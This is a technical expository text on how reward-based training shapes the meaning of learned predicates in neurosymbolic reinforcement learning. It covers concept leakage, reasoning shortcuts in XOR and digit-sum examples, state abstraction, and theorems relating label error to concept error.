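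Merging loses information. An engineer could rename the faulty `red_light` as `reason_to_stop`, and the car's explanations would then be true. But the network's two outputs still wouldn't distinguish a person from a lamp, so the ambulance couldn't use the renamed predicate unless the network learned that distinction.

A predicate with a shifted boundary is right about clear cases but differs from the intended meaning in borderline ones. For example, the designer and the network may draw the line for "near" at different distances, and a boundary that is useful for braking needn't be the one people have in mind. Overall accuracy may stay high, since few images fall between the two boundaries, so an engineer would need to look at how the errors cluster.

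The fourth kind is *concept leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information about something it shouldn't depend on. Suppose `red_light` is 0.91 for a red light on a dry road and 0.97 for one on a wet road. If the car treats anything above 0.5 as true, both readings are correct and concept accuracy is perfect. But the exact value still indicates whether the road is wet. A system that weighs its rules by the exact truth value, as the ladder program does, can act on that information while its explanations refer only to red lights.

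Marconato, Passerini and Teso illustrate leakage with pictures of simple white shapes on a black background. A network learns "shape" and "size" from full human labels, using pictures in which the shape is always in the centre. They then fix the network and give a second program only its values for shape and size. The second program has to tell whether a shape is nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. It does better than chance, which should be impossible because neither concept concerns position. So even complete labels for a concept don't guarantee that its learned values carry only the intended meaning.

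They measure leakage as the improvement that the concepts give to the best possible predictor of something that they shouldn't reveal:

$$\Lambda = \max_{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}[\log q_\lambda(y \mid x)] - \max_{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}[\log r_\gamma(y)]$$

The predictor $q_\lambda$ receives the learned concepts for image $x$, while $r_\gamma$ guesses $y$ without them. If the two corners are equally likely, $r_\gamma$ can score at best $-1$ bit on average. If $q_\lambda$ is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8, it scores about $-0.72$ bits. The leakage is the difference, 0.28 bits. Other researchers attribute leakage to representing yes-or-no concepts with decimals. On the causal account, decimals make leakage possible, but it happens because the concept responds to a second knob. The paper proves that concepts which meet its two conditions cannot leak.

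A predicate is strictly uninterpretable only if it has no describable pattern. The swapped, merged and shifted versions of `red_light` each have a meaning that fits in a short phrase, and someone who knew the phrase could predict when the predicate would fire. The leaky version has a describable core meaning plus something extra. Calling them all "opaque" would hide that most need a more accurate name, more training or both, and that someone has to examine a predicate to know which it needs.

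Showing that a predicate has no describable pattern is also hard. An engineer who finds nothing in common among the scenes where `red_light` fires has tried only the concepts that came to mind. A lighting specialist might notice that every scene contains a lamp that flickers at a certain rate. The engineer can therefore report only that nobody has found a description yet, and list the ones they tried.

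## How reward changes a predicate during training

Training shapes a learned predicate such as `left_of` through a very large number of small adjustments to the network that computes it. Each adjustment starts from a decision in the game, and tracing the steps from decision to adjustment shows what the network can learn from reward.

### One training step

The ladder game closely resembles Kangaroo, an Atari game in which a kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her child at the top of the screen while monkeys throw coconuts at her. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, built an agent for it whose predicates are small neural networks. One step of training goes roughly like this:

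1. The program reads the positions of the character and the ladder from the game's memory and computes the horizontal and vertical distance between them.
2. The valuation function turns these two numbers into a truth value for `left_of`, say 0.8.
3. The rules turn truth values into a score for each action. If "go right" requires both `left_of` and `same_floor`, and `same_floor` is 0.9, the program multiplies them and gets 0.72.
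4. The program converts the scores into probabilities and draws an action at random.
5. The game returns a reward, which is usually zero.
6. The program works out the *advantage*, which is how much better the action did than expected.
7. The training algorithm computes a *gradient*, which gives the effect of a small change in each network weight on the probability of the chosen action. It then shifts the weights to make the action more likely if the advantage was positive, and less likely if it was negative.

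The expectation in step 6 comes from a second network, the *critic*, which predicts the return from each state. In its simplest form the advantage is

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction before the action and $V(s')$ its prediction afterwards. Suppose the character takes a step towards a ladder and earns nothing, but the prediction rises from 5 to 6. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the advantage is 0.94, so the step counts as a success long before any points arrive. In practice the program gathers steps from 32 games running in parallel before it updates anything, and the algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), discourages large changes to the policy in a single update.

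### Three systems with ready-made predicates

In ordinary logic, a rule either fires or doesn't, and a tiny change in a truth value usually has no effect, so there is no gradient to follow. *Differentiable* logic replaces "and" and "or" with smooth arithmetic, such as the multiplication in step 3. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) applied this technique to reinforcement learning in a system called NLRL. NLRL generates many candidate rules from templates, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights to increase reward.

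NLRL learned to stack four blocks with an average return of 0.910, out of a possible 0.940. Given seven blocks without further training, it scored 0.828, while an ordinary neural network that had mastered four blocks scored −0.980. But the program that translated each arrangement of blocks into facts such as `on(a, b)` was hand-written. Jiang and Luo noted that a neural network could do the translation and be trained together with the rules, but left that for future work.

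NLRL created some auxiliary predicates, defined by rules over the given ones. In the stacking task, one of them picked out blocks directly on the floor, which is easy to understand. Another, `pred1(X, Y)`, was true when X was any block and Y was the top block of any column. Jiang and Luo found no meaningful interpretation for it, although the agent's final rule relied on it indirectly.

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, a system that uses a trained neural agent to find good rules. NUDGE added conditions to simple rules one at a time and kept the rules that chose the same actions as the neural agent. Reward then adjusted the weights of these rules, but not the functions behind predicates such as `closeby`.

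Their experiments also show why knowing what a predicate means is useful. In one game, the agent is a fish that eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. In a variant, colour decides which fish are safe to eat. The researchers replaced the size predicate in the rules with `same_color`, and the agent scored 3.26 without retraining, against −0.37 for a neural agent. The edit works only if `same_color` tracks colour.

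In *BlendRL*, Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) added a neural policy that works directly from pixels and shares control with the rules. Their agent scored 12,619 in Kangaroo, compared with 3,058 for NUDGE and 790 for a purely neural agent. The GRAIL paper calls BlendRL's valuation functions hand-crafted, but according to the BlendRL paper, the language model GPT-4o wrote them as Python code. Either way, they were finished before training started. The code for `left_of` compares horizontal positions and multiplies the result by a test of whether the objects are on the same level.

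NLRL, NUDGE and BlendRL did not use reward to ground their named predicates, so their high scores are little evidence of whether reward can do so. Researchers still often assume ready-made predicates. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) takes the map from game states to predicates as given. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) trains a network to produce truth values from raw images, but its agent learns by imitating an expert rather than from reward.

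### From the advantage to the truth value

All these reward-trained systems use some version of the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average return, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\psi$ stands for the weights that training may change. In NUDGE these are the weights of the rules. If they are the weights inside the valuation functions, the chain rule of calculus splits the gradient into two factors for each predicate $p$:

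$$\nabla_\psi \log \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_p \frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial v_p(s)}\,\nabla_\psi v_p(s)$$

The first factor is how the predicate's truth value affects the probability of the action, which depends on the rules. The second is how the network's weights affect the truth value. Neither formula depends on whether the character is in fact left of the ladder. Training raises a truth value if doing so makes highly rewarded actions more likely.

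Take a program with just two rules, "go right if `left_of`" and "go left if `right_of`". Write $v_L$ and $v_R$ for the two truth values, and let the program choose between the actions in proportion to them:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{v_L}{v_L + v_R}$$

Early in training the character stands left of a ladder it can use, with $v_L = 0.6$ and $v_R = 0.4$. It goes right with probability 0.6. The derivatives with respect to $v_L$ are

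$$\frac{\partial \log P(\text{right})}{\partial v_L} = \frac{1}{v_L} - \frac{1}{v_L + v_R} = 0.667$$

$$\frac{\partial \log P(\text{left})}{\partial v_L} = -\frac{1}{v_L + v_R} = -1$$

Suppose going right has an advantage of +1 and going left an advantage of −1. Averaged over the two actions, the gradient on $v_L$ is

$$0.6 \times 1 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times (-1) \times (-1) = 0.8$$

Both actions push $v_L$ up, one because it succeeded and the other because it failed. The same calculation for $v_R$ gives −1.2. If training could change the truth values directly, a step of one tenth of the gradient would take $v_L$ to 0.68 and $v_R$ to 0.28, and the character would then go right 71% of the time. Training actually changes the network's weights, so truth values at nearby positions change as well.

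In this state, reward moves the predicate towards the meaning of its name, but only up to a point, because the action probabilities depend on the ratio of the two truth values. Values of 0.06 and 0.04 would produce the same behaviour as 0.6 and 0.4, although the first pair are both close to false, as if the character were on neither side of the ladder. Jiang and Luo had this problem with rule weights. When they divided each action's score by the total, the agent needed only to keep the right action ahead of the others, which led to what they call "tricky policies". So they used the ratio only when the scores added up to at least 1. Below that, they split the missing probability equally among all actions, so that an agent had to raise its scores to act decisively.

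### Drift towards "going right pays here"

Now the character is left of a different ladder, which is on another platform, and the only ladder it can reach is to its left. Going right has an advantage of −1 and going left +1, so every sign in the calculation flips and the gradient on $v_L$ is −0.8. The truth value of `left_of` falls, even though the character is left of the ladder on the other platform.

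The network can satisfy both requirements because its inputs include the vertical distance. It learns to give high values for ladders on the same platform and low values for the rest. Over many such updates, the predicate's meaning shifts from "left of the ladder" towards "going right leads to reward here".

Whether this drift counts as an error depends on what people meant by the predicate's name. In the GRAIL paper, Shindo and colleagues describe "left of the ladder" in Kangaroo as meaning to the left and on the same platform, in which case the drift improves the grounding. If people meant only horizontal position, the drift makes the predicate worse. Reward can also make the predicate depend on things other than platforms. If monkeys often wait at a certain distance from the ladder, going right earns less reward there, and $v_L$ falls at that distance too, so the network can learn where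 monkeys tend to be even though its input contains no information about them.

A more precise rule can protect the predicate. BlendRL's rule for going right requires both `left_of` and `same_floor`. It multiplies their values, so the gradient on each is proportional to the value of the other. If `same_floor` is 0.02 for the ladder on the other platform, that ladder changes `left_of` only one fiftieth as much as it would if `same_floor` were 1. This works if `same_floor` is already correct. If the program is still learning both, a bad outcome lowers both, and `left_of` may take on part of the meaning of `same_floor`. It is less likely that `same_floor` will take on part of the meaning of `left_of`, because the rule for going left uses `same_floor` too. If `same_floor` started to depend on which side of the ladder the character was on, one of the two rules would stop working.

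### Where the signal is weak

The training data consist of the states the agent reaches. A state it never visits contributes nothing to the gradient, so the predicate's value there is whatever the network produces after learning from other states. The floor detector for `left_of` could therefore persist in a game where the character never walks past a ladder. Further training can make the problem worse, because a skilled agent makes fewer detours and so provides less varied data.

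Some predicates may get hardly any data. In Seaquest, another Atari game, the player steers a submarine, rescues six divers and surfaces before the oxygen runs out. The purely neural agents in the BlendRL experiments concentrated on shooting sharks and never refilled their oxygen. An agent that played like this while learning `full_divers` would probably never see a case where the predicate should be true.

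Even a visited object may have little influence. When a screen shows several ladders, BlendRL combines their scores with a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\text{softor}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \gamma \log \sum_i \exp(x_i / \gamma)$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ controls smoothing, not discounting. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and two ladders scoring 0.7 and 0.4, about 95% of the gradient goes to the first. If the character should have headed for the second ladder, its low score gets almost no correction.

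The size of rewards matters too. Since the gradient is proportional to the advantage, one visit with an advantage of 20 can outweigh nineteen with an advantage of −1 if they affect the same weights. Shindo and colleagues suspect that a large reward for reaching the top explains why some of GRAIL's `on_ladder` predicates were biased towards the top platform. The critic should reduce this effect as its predictions improve, because a reward it predicts exactly yields no advantage, but it has few examples of a rare reward to learn from.

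A neural policy that shares control with the rules can also starve the predicates of training. BlendRL and GRAIL mix the two policies like this:

$$\pi = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}} + (1 - \beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}$$

If the neural policy goes right with probability 0.9 in the earlier state, where $v_L = 0.6$ and $v_R = 0.4$, and $\beta$ is 0.95, the combined probability of going right is 0.885. The derivative of its logarithm with respect to $v_L$ falls about thirtyfold, from 0.667 to about 0.023. As the neural policy improves, the return depends less on `left_of`, so the predicate can stay close to its random starting point while the score rises.

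BlendRL counters this with a bonus for sharing control between its two policies, which is largest at $\beta = 0.5$. When rules rather than a neural network set $\beta$, the agents used the two policies more evenly and scored about twice as much in both Kangaroo and Seaquest. But the bonus only keeps the rules in use and doesn't depend on what their predicates mean.

The rules that set $\beta$ have predicates of their own. One of them hands control to the neural policy if a monkey is `closeby`. In BlendRL this is fixed code, but if reward trained it, the gradient would depend on the difference between the two policies:

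$$\frac{\partial \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \beta} = \pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid s)$$

Training would therefore raise `closeby` wherever the neural policy was more likely to choose a high-reward action. The predicate's meaning would drift towards "the neural policy does better here". At first, that might be a fair description of having a monkey nearby, but it might come to apply to the whole screen as the neural policy improved.

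### Learning rules and predicates together

Now suppose the program also has to learn how much weight to put on each rule. A rule with weight $w$ and a single condition with value $v$ adds $w \cdot v$ to the score of its action. The gradient on $v$ is proportional to $w$, and the gradient on $w$ is proportional to $v$. A predicate that appears only in a rule with weight 0.05 therefore learns twenty times more slowly than it would at weight 1. A sensible rule also looks useless while its predicate is still close to random, so training may reduce the rule's weight, which makes the predicate learn even more slowly.

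The agent can't judge a rule without knowing what its predicates mean, but the predicates are learned only through the rules. The GRAIL paper calls this a circular dependency. BlendRL could train everything at once because its predicates were complete from the start. Shindo and colleagues split GRAIL's training into two stages. In the first, they kept the rule weights fixed, switched off the neural policy and removed the enemies from the game, so that they trained only the predicates and the critic. In the second, they froze the predicates and trained the neural policy and the blending in the full game.

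This removes the circularity, but someone (here, a language model) has to write suitable rules in advance, and the predicates can't adapt to anything that first appears in the second stage.

### When a swap costs nothing

The GRAIL paper also warns that an agent might swap the concepts of left and right, because nothing in the learning process prevents it. Whether anything prevents the swap depends on the rules.

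If the two rules are fixed, a swap reverses the character's behaviour. With $v_L = 0.4$ and $v_R = 0.6$ in the first state of the worked example, the character walks away from the ladder 60% of the time. The gradient on $v_L$ is then +1.2, stronger than before, and training pushes the values back to the correct ones. GRAIL learned its predicates under these conditions, with fixed rule weights and with `left_of` and `right_of` leading to opposite actions. The faulty predicates the paper shows involve ladders on the wrong platform and a bias towards the top, not a swap of left and right.

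If the program learns the rules too, a swap can be free. Give it four candidate rules, linking each of the two predicates to each of the two directions, and let reward choose their weights. Two different agents can come out of this:

| | Intended meanings | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| `left_of` is true when the character is | left of the ladder | right of the ladder |
| `right_of` is true when the character is | right of the ladder | left of the ladder |
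| Rule for going right | go right if `left_of` | go right if `right_of` |
| Rule for going left | go left if `right_of` | go left if `left_of` |
| Result | walks to the ladder | walks to the ladder |

The agents behave identically in every state, so they earn the same reward under any reward function. If the starting weights are random, with no bias toward either predicate, training is equally likely to produce either agent. A reader at least gets a hint in this case, because "go right if right of the ladder" looks odd.

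There is no such hint when fixed rules treat two predicates the same way, as the rule for the car treated `red_light` and `pedestrian`. Similarly, in BlendRL's rules for Seaquest, the submarine goes up if `oxygen_low` (weight 0.21) or if `full_divers` (weight 0.22). If a program learned both predicates from the whole screen and swapped them, the submarine would still surface at almost exactly the right times, but when it surfaced because it was low on oxygen, the explanation would be that it had six divers on board.

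Two features of the actual system would work against this swap. The rules that divide control between the two policies also use these predicates, weighting `full_divers` at 1.0 and `oxygen_low` at only 0.02, so a swap would change when the action rules have control. A designer can also restrict each predicate's inputs. A network that receives only the level of the oxygen bar can't learn to count divers. GRAIL restricts its networks this way, giving each one only the distance to a particular type of object.

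### Soft truth values and readable rules

Training by gradient depends on truth values between 0 and 1, and these have a cost of their own. A common way to produce them is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A single number sets how steep it is. Suppose a predicate should become true at a certain boundary, and consider a point one unit past it:

| Steepness | Truth value one unit past the boundary | Slope there |
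|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

The gentle curve gives 0.73, which is a vague answer to a yes-or-no question, but it has enough slope for training to move the boundary. The steep curve gives a clear answer but almost no gradient, so if its boundary is in the wrong place, training on cases like this one will barely move it.

Graf and Emami (2024) sum up the trade-off as "the more learnable, the less interpretable" in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*. Their main evidence comes from simulated heating and cooling of a house, where electricity cost ten times as much between noon and 6 p.m. They trained soft decision trees, in which each branch compares a weighted mixture of all the inputs with a threshold instead of testing a single input. Some trees started from a good hand-written rule, which was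 to cool the house before the price went up. These generally stayed close enough to the rule for rounding to turn them back into readable decisions, but trees that started from random weights did not.

Graf and Emami also found exceptions. In two small demonstrations with a different technique, logical neural networks, every weight settled at 0 or 1 and the rules were fully readable. In one of them, they started with gentle sigmoids and made them steeper during training. But they suspect that the method found a simple yes-or-no rule in both cases because that was the best solution. The trade-off is therefore only a tendency, and it mainly concerns the rules. For instance, the demonstration that learned how a heating switch works used a predicate `cold` that the researchers had defined themselves as an indoor temperature below a chosen value. However, the same choice of steepness arises for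 a learned valuation function that ends in a sigmoid.

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, take a different approach and leave the predicates unnamed until training is over. In one of their tasks an agent has to open three doors in a corridor and walk through them, and it has a view of a three-by-three grid of cells. A network turns this view into a set of invented predicates with values between −1 (false) and 1 (true), and a logic layer chooses actions from them. Reward trains both parts together. An additional penalty discourages undecided values:

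$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\,1 - |f_i|\,\bigr|$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of the $i$th of $N$ predicates. The penalty is 0.4 for a value of 0.6 or −0.6 and zero for 1 or −1, so it doesn't influence which cases are true. After training, the method rounds every predicate to true or false and searches for the smallest set of raw observations that defines it. This produces a short program with conditions such as `a_3`, each with a definition that people can look up.

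This worked in most runs. Of 32 agents, 6 never learned to reach the end of the corridor in time, and Baugh and colleagues say that the extra penalties make it harder for training to find a good solution. Of the other 26, 25 became logic programs that finished in the fewest possible steps. In one failed conversion they examine, a rule's three conditions had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. Rounding made the weights equal, and the program then recommended two actions at once. In Blackjack, rounding lowered the share of hands won from 42.2% to 40.8%.

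Because the successful programs consisted of readable rules, the researchers could adapt them by hand. When they changed what the agent had to do at the goal, they edited a few rules and it succeeded without retraining, while an ordinary neural agent failed. But leaving the predicates unnamed doesn't help an engineer who needs one for a particular concept. If the car's rules have to mention pedestrians, reward may or may not produce a predicate that picks them out, and the definitions found after training can only show whether it did.

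## Why correct behaviour does not fix a predicate's meaning

Reward-only training stops changing a predicate once the program's actions earn the maximum reward. If several meanings of the predicate lead to the same actions, training can end with any of them. In a small task, we can list and count these meanings.

A hallway has a light switch at each end, and its lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). A robot's camera shows both switches but not the lamp. A neural network computes two predicates, `left_up` and `right_up`, from each picture. The robot then applies the rule that the lamp is on if exactly one of them is true. Each training picture has a label for whether the lamp was on, but none for the positions of the switches.

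### Three functions

The theory describes this system with three functions. The *concept extractor* $f$ is the network, which turns a picture $x$ into a pair of truth values, such as (1, 0) for "left up, right down". The *inference layer* $\beta$ is the rule, which turns the pair into an answer. The *concept remapping* $\alpha$ maps the switches' true positions to the positions the network outputs. If both predicates have their intended meaning, $\alpha$ is the identity, which leaves every pair unchanged. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as any other remapping that still gives the right answers.

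Write $f^*$ for the extractor that people intended. Marconato and colleagues show that a system reaches the best possible training score exactly when

$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta(f^*(x))$$

for essentially every picture $x$ that can turn up in training. The equation compares answers, and the predicates appear in it only through the answers they lead to. So if $\beta$ gives the same answer for two different pairs, we can build a second extractor that outputs one pair wherever $f^*$ outputs the other, and it will score just as well.

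The result assumes correct rules, error-free labels and unlimited data. The problem therefore differs from ordinary overfitting, where a network memorises accidental features of a small sample. More data usually reduces overfitting, but more pictures of the same kind would not fix the predicate's meaning.

### Counting the meanings of two switches

There are four possible pairs of switch positions, and $\alpha$ can send each of them to any of the four. That makes $4^4 = 256$ remappings. To keep the answers right, $\alpha$ must send every pair to one with the same lamp state:

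| True positions (left, right) | Lamp | Outputs that give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | off | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | on | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | on | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | off | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |

With two choices in each row, $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$ remappings always give the right answer. One of them is the identity, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

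One of the shortcuts outputs (0, 0) whenever the lamp is off and (0, 1) whenever it is on, so `left_up` is never true and `right_up` means "the lamp is on". The network computes the XOR itself, and the rule returns the result unchanged. Another shortcut swaps up and down for both switches. It always predicts the lamp correctly, because exactly one switch is up whenever exactly one is down.

Suppose the designers cut each picture in half and have the same network read each switch separately. The network can do only four things with a switch position: keep it, flip it, always output "up" or always output "down". The last two fail because they produce the pair (1, 1) or (0, 0) every time, so the rule always concludes that the lamp is off. The network must therefore keep both positions or flip both, and flipping both is the only shortcut. Two different networks, one for each switch, give the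 same result, since flipping only one switch would make every answer wrong.

The general count comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023):

$$\text{shortcuts} = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in training}\} - 1$$

Here $g$ is a true combination of concept values, and the sum runs over the remappings that the network can learn. The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and the final $-1$ excludes the identity remapping from the count. The formula covers only *deterministic* remappings, which always map the same true combination to the same result. It also assumes that each picture has one definite set of true concept values and that the rules give one answer for each set.

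### Rules and data that leave no choice

Changing the wiring changes the count. Suppose the left switch adds two units of brightness and the right switch adds one, so that

$$Y = 2C_1 + C_2$$

The lamp now has four brightness levels, from 0 to 3, and each level comes from only one pair of switch positions. A network that always gets the brightness right must therefore have read both switches correctly.

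If instead either switch is enough to turn on the lamp, three of the four pairs give the answer "on". A remapping can send each of these three pairs to any of the three, so there are $3^3 = 27$ valid remappings, 26 of which are shortcuts. In general, $M$ combinations with the same answer multiply the count by $M^M$. The car that stops for a red light or a pedestrian follows the same kind of rule as this lamp.

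| Wiring | Shortcuts if the network sees the whole picture | Shortcuts if one network reads each switch separately |
|---|---|---|
| $2C_1 + C_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one switch up (XOR) | 15 | 1 |
| At least one switch up | 26 | 0 |

The last row has the most shortcuts in one column and none in the other. If one network reads each switch separately, it must call a lowered switch "down", or its labels would imply that the lamp is on when both switches are down. It must then call a raised switch "up", or its labels would imply that the lamp is off when only one switch is raised. The car can't benefit from separate readings because nobody can split a dashcam image into one half with the lights and another with the people.

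Most realistic rules are closer to the XOR than to the four brightness levels. The driving dataset behind the car example has 20 yes-or-no concepts and four actions, each of which is either allowed or not (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*). The concepts have about a million combinations. Some can't occur, since a light isn't red and green at once, but the rest map to only 16 possible combinations of actions.

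Gaps in the training data allow more remappings. If no training picture shows both switches up, a network can output any of the four pairs for that case, and the number of XOR remappings that give the right answer on every training picture rises from 16 to 32. Half of the 32 give the wrong answer when both switches are up.

When a network learns from sums of handwritten digits, the choice of training sums can determine whether correct answers require reading the digits correctly. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and a network that reads each digit separately. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the training sums, and 59 of them are wrong. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore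 4 as well, which leaves six readings. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 and 2 correctly, so only the intended reading remains.

If the training data contains every pair of digits, a network that reads each image separately has no shortcuts, but one that reads both images together can still swap the digits, since 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 have the same sum.

### From labels to rewards

Suppose the robot's job is to leave the hallway dark, and it can either press a switch or do nothing. Its rule is to press if exactly one of `left_up` and `right_up` is true. It earns one point if the lamp is off afterwards and no points otherwise.

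In every hallway only one of the two actions earns the point, so a robot with a perfect score presses exactly when the lamp is on. The same 16 remappings achieve this, and 15 of them are shortcuts. Learning from rewards is slower than learning from labels, because a label gives the right answer for each picture and a reward only shows how well the chosen action turned out. But if the robot tries both actions often enough in every situation, the set of remappings with a perfect score is the same as with labels. A reward of ten points instead of one wouldn't change the set either.

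Rewards can also constrain a network less than labels do. Suppose the owner checks only the hallways where the lamp was on at the start, and gives the robot its point for any action in the others. When both switches are up or both are down, the network may now output any of the four pairs. The number of optimal remappings rises to $4 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 64$, of which 63 are shortcuts.

For a task that ends after one action, with a network that can learn any remapping and with every situation in the training data, the number of optimal remappings is

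$$N = \prod_{g} \bigl|\{c : \beta(c) \in A^*(g)\}\bigr|$$

where $A^*(g)$ is the set of actions that earn the most in situation $g$. Each factor is the number of outputs $c$ that lead to one of those actions. The more often several actions tie for best, the larger the product. In the extreme case, where every action always earns the same, all 256 remappings are optimal.

Small details of the reward can therefore have a large effect. With a penalty of a tenth of a point for pressing a switch, doing nothing becomes the only best action when the lamp is already off. The ties disappear, so the count falls from 64 back to 16. An owner might add this penalty to save wear on the switches, without considering what `left_up` means.

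Separate networks also do less to prevent unintended meanings under the forgiving reward. With one network for each switch, four remappings are optimal instead of two. In the two extra ones, one predicate is always true and the other is always false, so the robot presses a switch in every hallway without using the picture and still earns the full reward. If both switches share one network, these two remappings are impossible, because a network with a constant output would give both predicates the same value.

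### What an agent has to tell apart to act well

Reinforcement learning researchers came to a similar conclusion long before anyone wrote about reasoning shortcuts. They wanted to shrink large problems by treating some states as if they were the same, which they call *state abstraction*. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted such methods by what they preserve. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards.) From strictest to loosest, the five kinds are:

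| What the abstraction preserves | When two states may share a group |
|---|---|
| The one-step model | Every action earns the same reward and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities |
| The returns under every policy | Every action has the same expected return, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards |
| The optimal returns | Every action has the same expected return if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
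| The best action and its return | They have a best action in common, with the same expected return |
| The best action | They have a best action in common |

An agent with a fixed optimal policy has to tell two states apart only if no single action is best in both.

Under the robot's original reward, each action earns the same in "both up" as in "both down", and the task ends after one action. Even the strictest abstraction therefore groups them together, so no method that learns only from rewards and their consequences could distinguish them. Under the forgiving reward, the first three kinds of abstraction still separate "lamp on" from "lamp off", because doing nothing earns a point only when the lamp is off. The last two kinds merge all four situations, because pressing is always a best action and always earns one point.

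*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, reports that planning with any of the first four kinds finds a policy that is optimal in the original task, but planning with the last and loosest kind may not. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the return of each action in each state, has the same weakness. The paper gives the example of a small grid world whose states have four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the optimal returns required both coordinates and the colour. Preserving only the best action and its return required both coordinates, and preserving only the best action required one. But planning with that one coordinate produced a worse policy.

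A program that estimates returns from its predicates needs finer predicates than one that only uses them to choose actions. Walsh and colleagues add that direct policy search may still work with the coarsest predicates. The ladder program is closer to that case because it uses its predicates to choose actions, while the critic estimates returns.

Even the strictest abstraction only determines which states belong together, not what each group is called. The robot that flips both switches tells all four situations apart, but both of its predicates are wrong every time.

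### What the theorems guarantee

How wrong can the predicates be when every answer is right? Marconato and colleagues restate a theorem that Yang and colleagues proved in 2024. It depends on the *knowledge complexity* of the rules, which is the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out:

$$\text{KC} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\text{number of } c \text{ that the rules exclude when the label is } y\bigr]$$

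With four combinations, the maximum knowledge complexity is 3, where every label excludes three combinations and leaves one. The lamp with four brightness levels reaches this maximum. With the XOR wiring, each label excludes two combinations, so the knowledge complexity is 2.

The theorem states that below the maximum, some extractor has no label error but an unbounded concept error. It assumes that the network can learn any function from pictures to concepts and that the labels depend on the pictures only through the concepts.

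The concept error can be unbounded even when mistakes are rare, because the theorem measures it as the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true combination. With natural logarithms, $-\log p$ is 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand, 13.8 for one in a million, and infinite for zero. A network that is completely certain of a wrong combination in one picture out of a thousand therefore has an infinite error, even if it is perfect on the other 999. The theorem shows that correct answers don't prevent confident mistakes about concepts, but it doesn't show that such mistakes are frequent.

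A more encouraging theorem, which Wang and colleagues proved in 2023, applies when one network reads each part of the input separately, as with the digits in a sum. It requires the rules to be *unambiguous*, which in this theorem means that if all $k$ parts show the same concept, the label reveals which one. Two 3s add up to 6 and no other pair of equal digits does, so digit sums pass. The XOR fails, since two raised switches and two lowered ones both leave the lamp off. For unambiguous rules,

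$$\text{concept error} \le O\bigl(\text{label error}^{1/k}\bigr)$$

as the label error approaches zero. Here both errors are simply shares of wrong outputs. The exponent comes from cases where the network makes the same mistake in every part. If one image in ten is a 3 that the network reads as a 5, then about one pair in a hundred consists of two such images, and their sum comes out as 10 instead of 6. A label error of 1% is therefore compatible with a concept error of around 10%, up to a constant.

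Under the theorem's estimate, the number of training examples needed for a concept error of at most $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^k$. Halving the error takes about four times as many examples for pairs and about 32 times as many for groups of five. The result requires that some network of the chosen design can solve the task perfectly, and that the design is not so flexible that it could fit any labelling of any number of examples.

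The argument depends on pairs of equal digits turning up in training. The MNIST-Half benchmark, built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, contains only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. None of its training examples contains two 2s. Takemura and Inoue (2026) point out in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* that three readings fit all four sums if the network can output the digits from 0 to 4. One is correct, and another reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

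The theorem doesn't help with the car example either. The car's rule is unambiguous in this sense, since the car goes when neither predicate is true and stops when both are. But the theorem covers one kind of concept in several separate inputs, while `red_light` and `pedestrian` are different concepts that come from the same image. Predicates such as `left_of(agent, ladder)` fit the theorem better when a screen contains several ladders and the same small network evaluates each of them.

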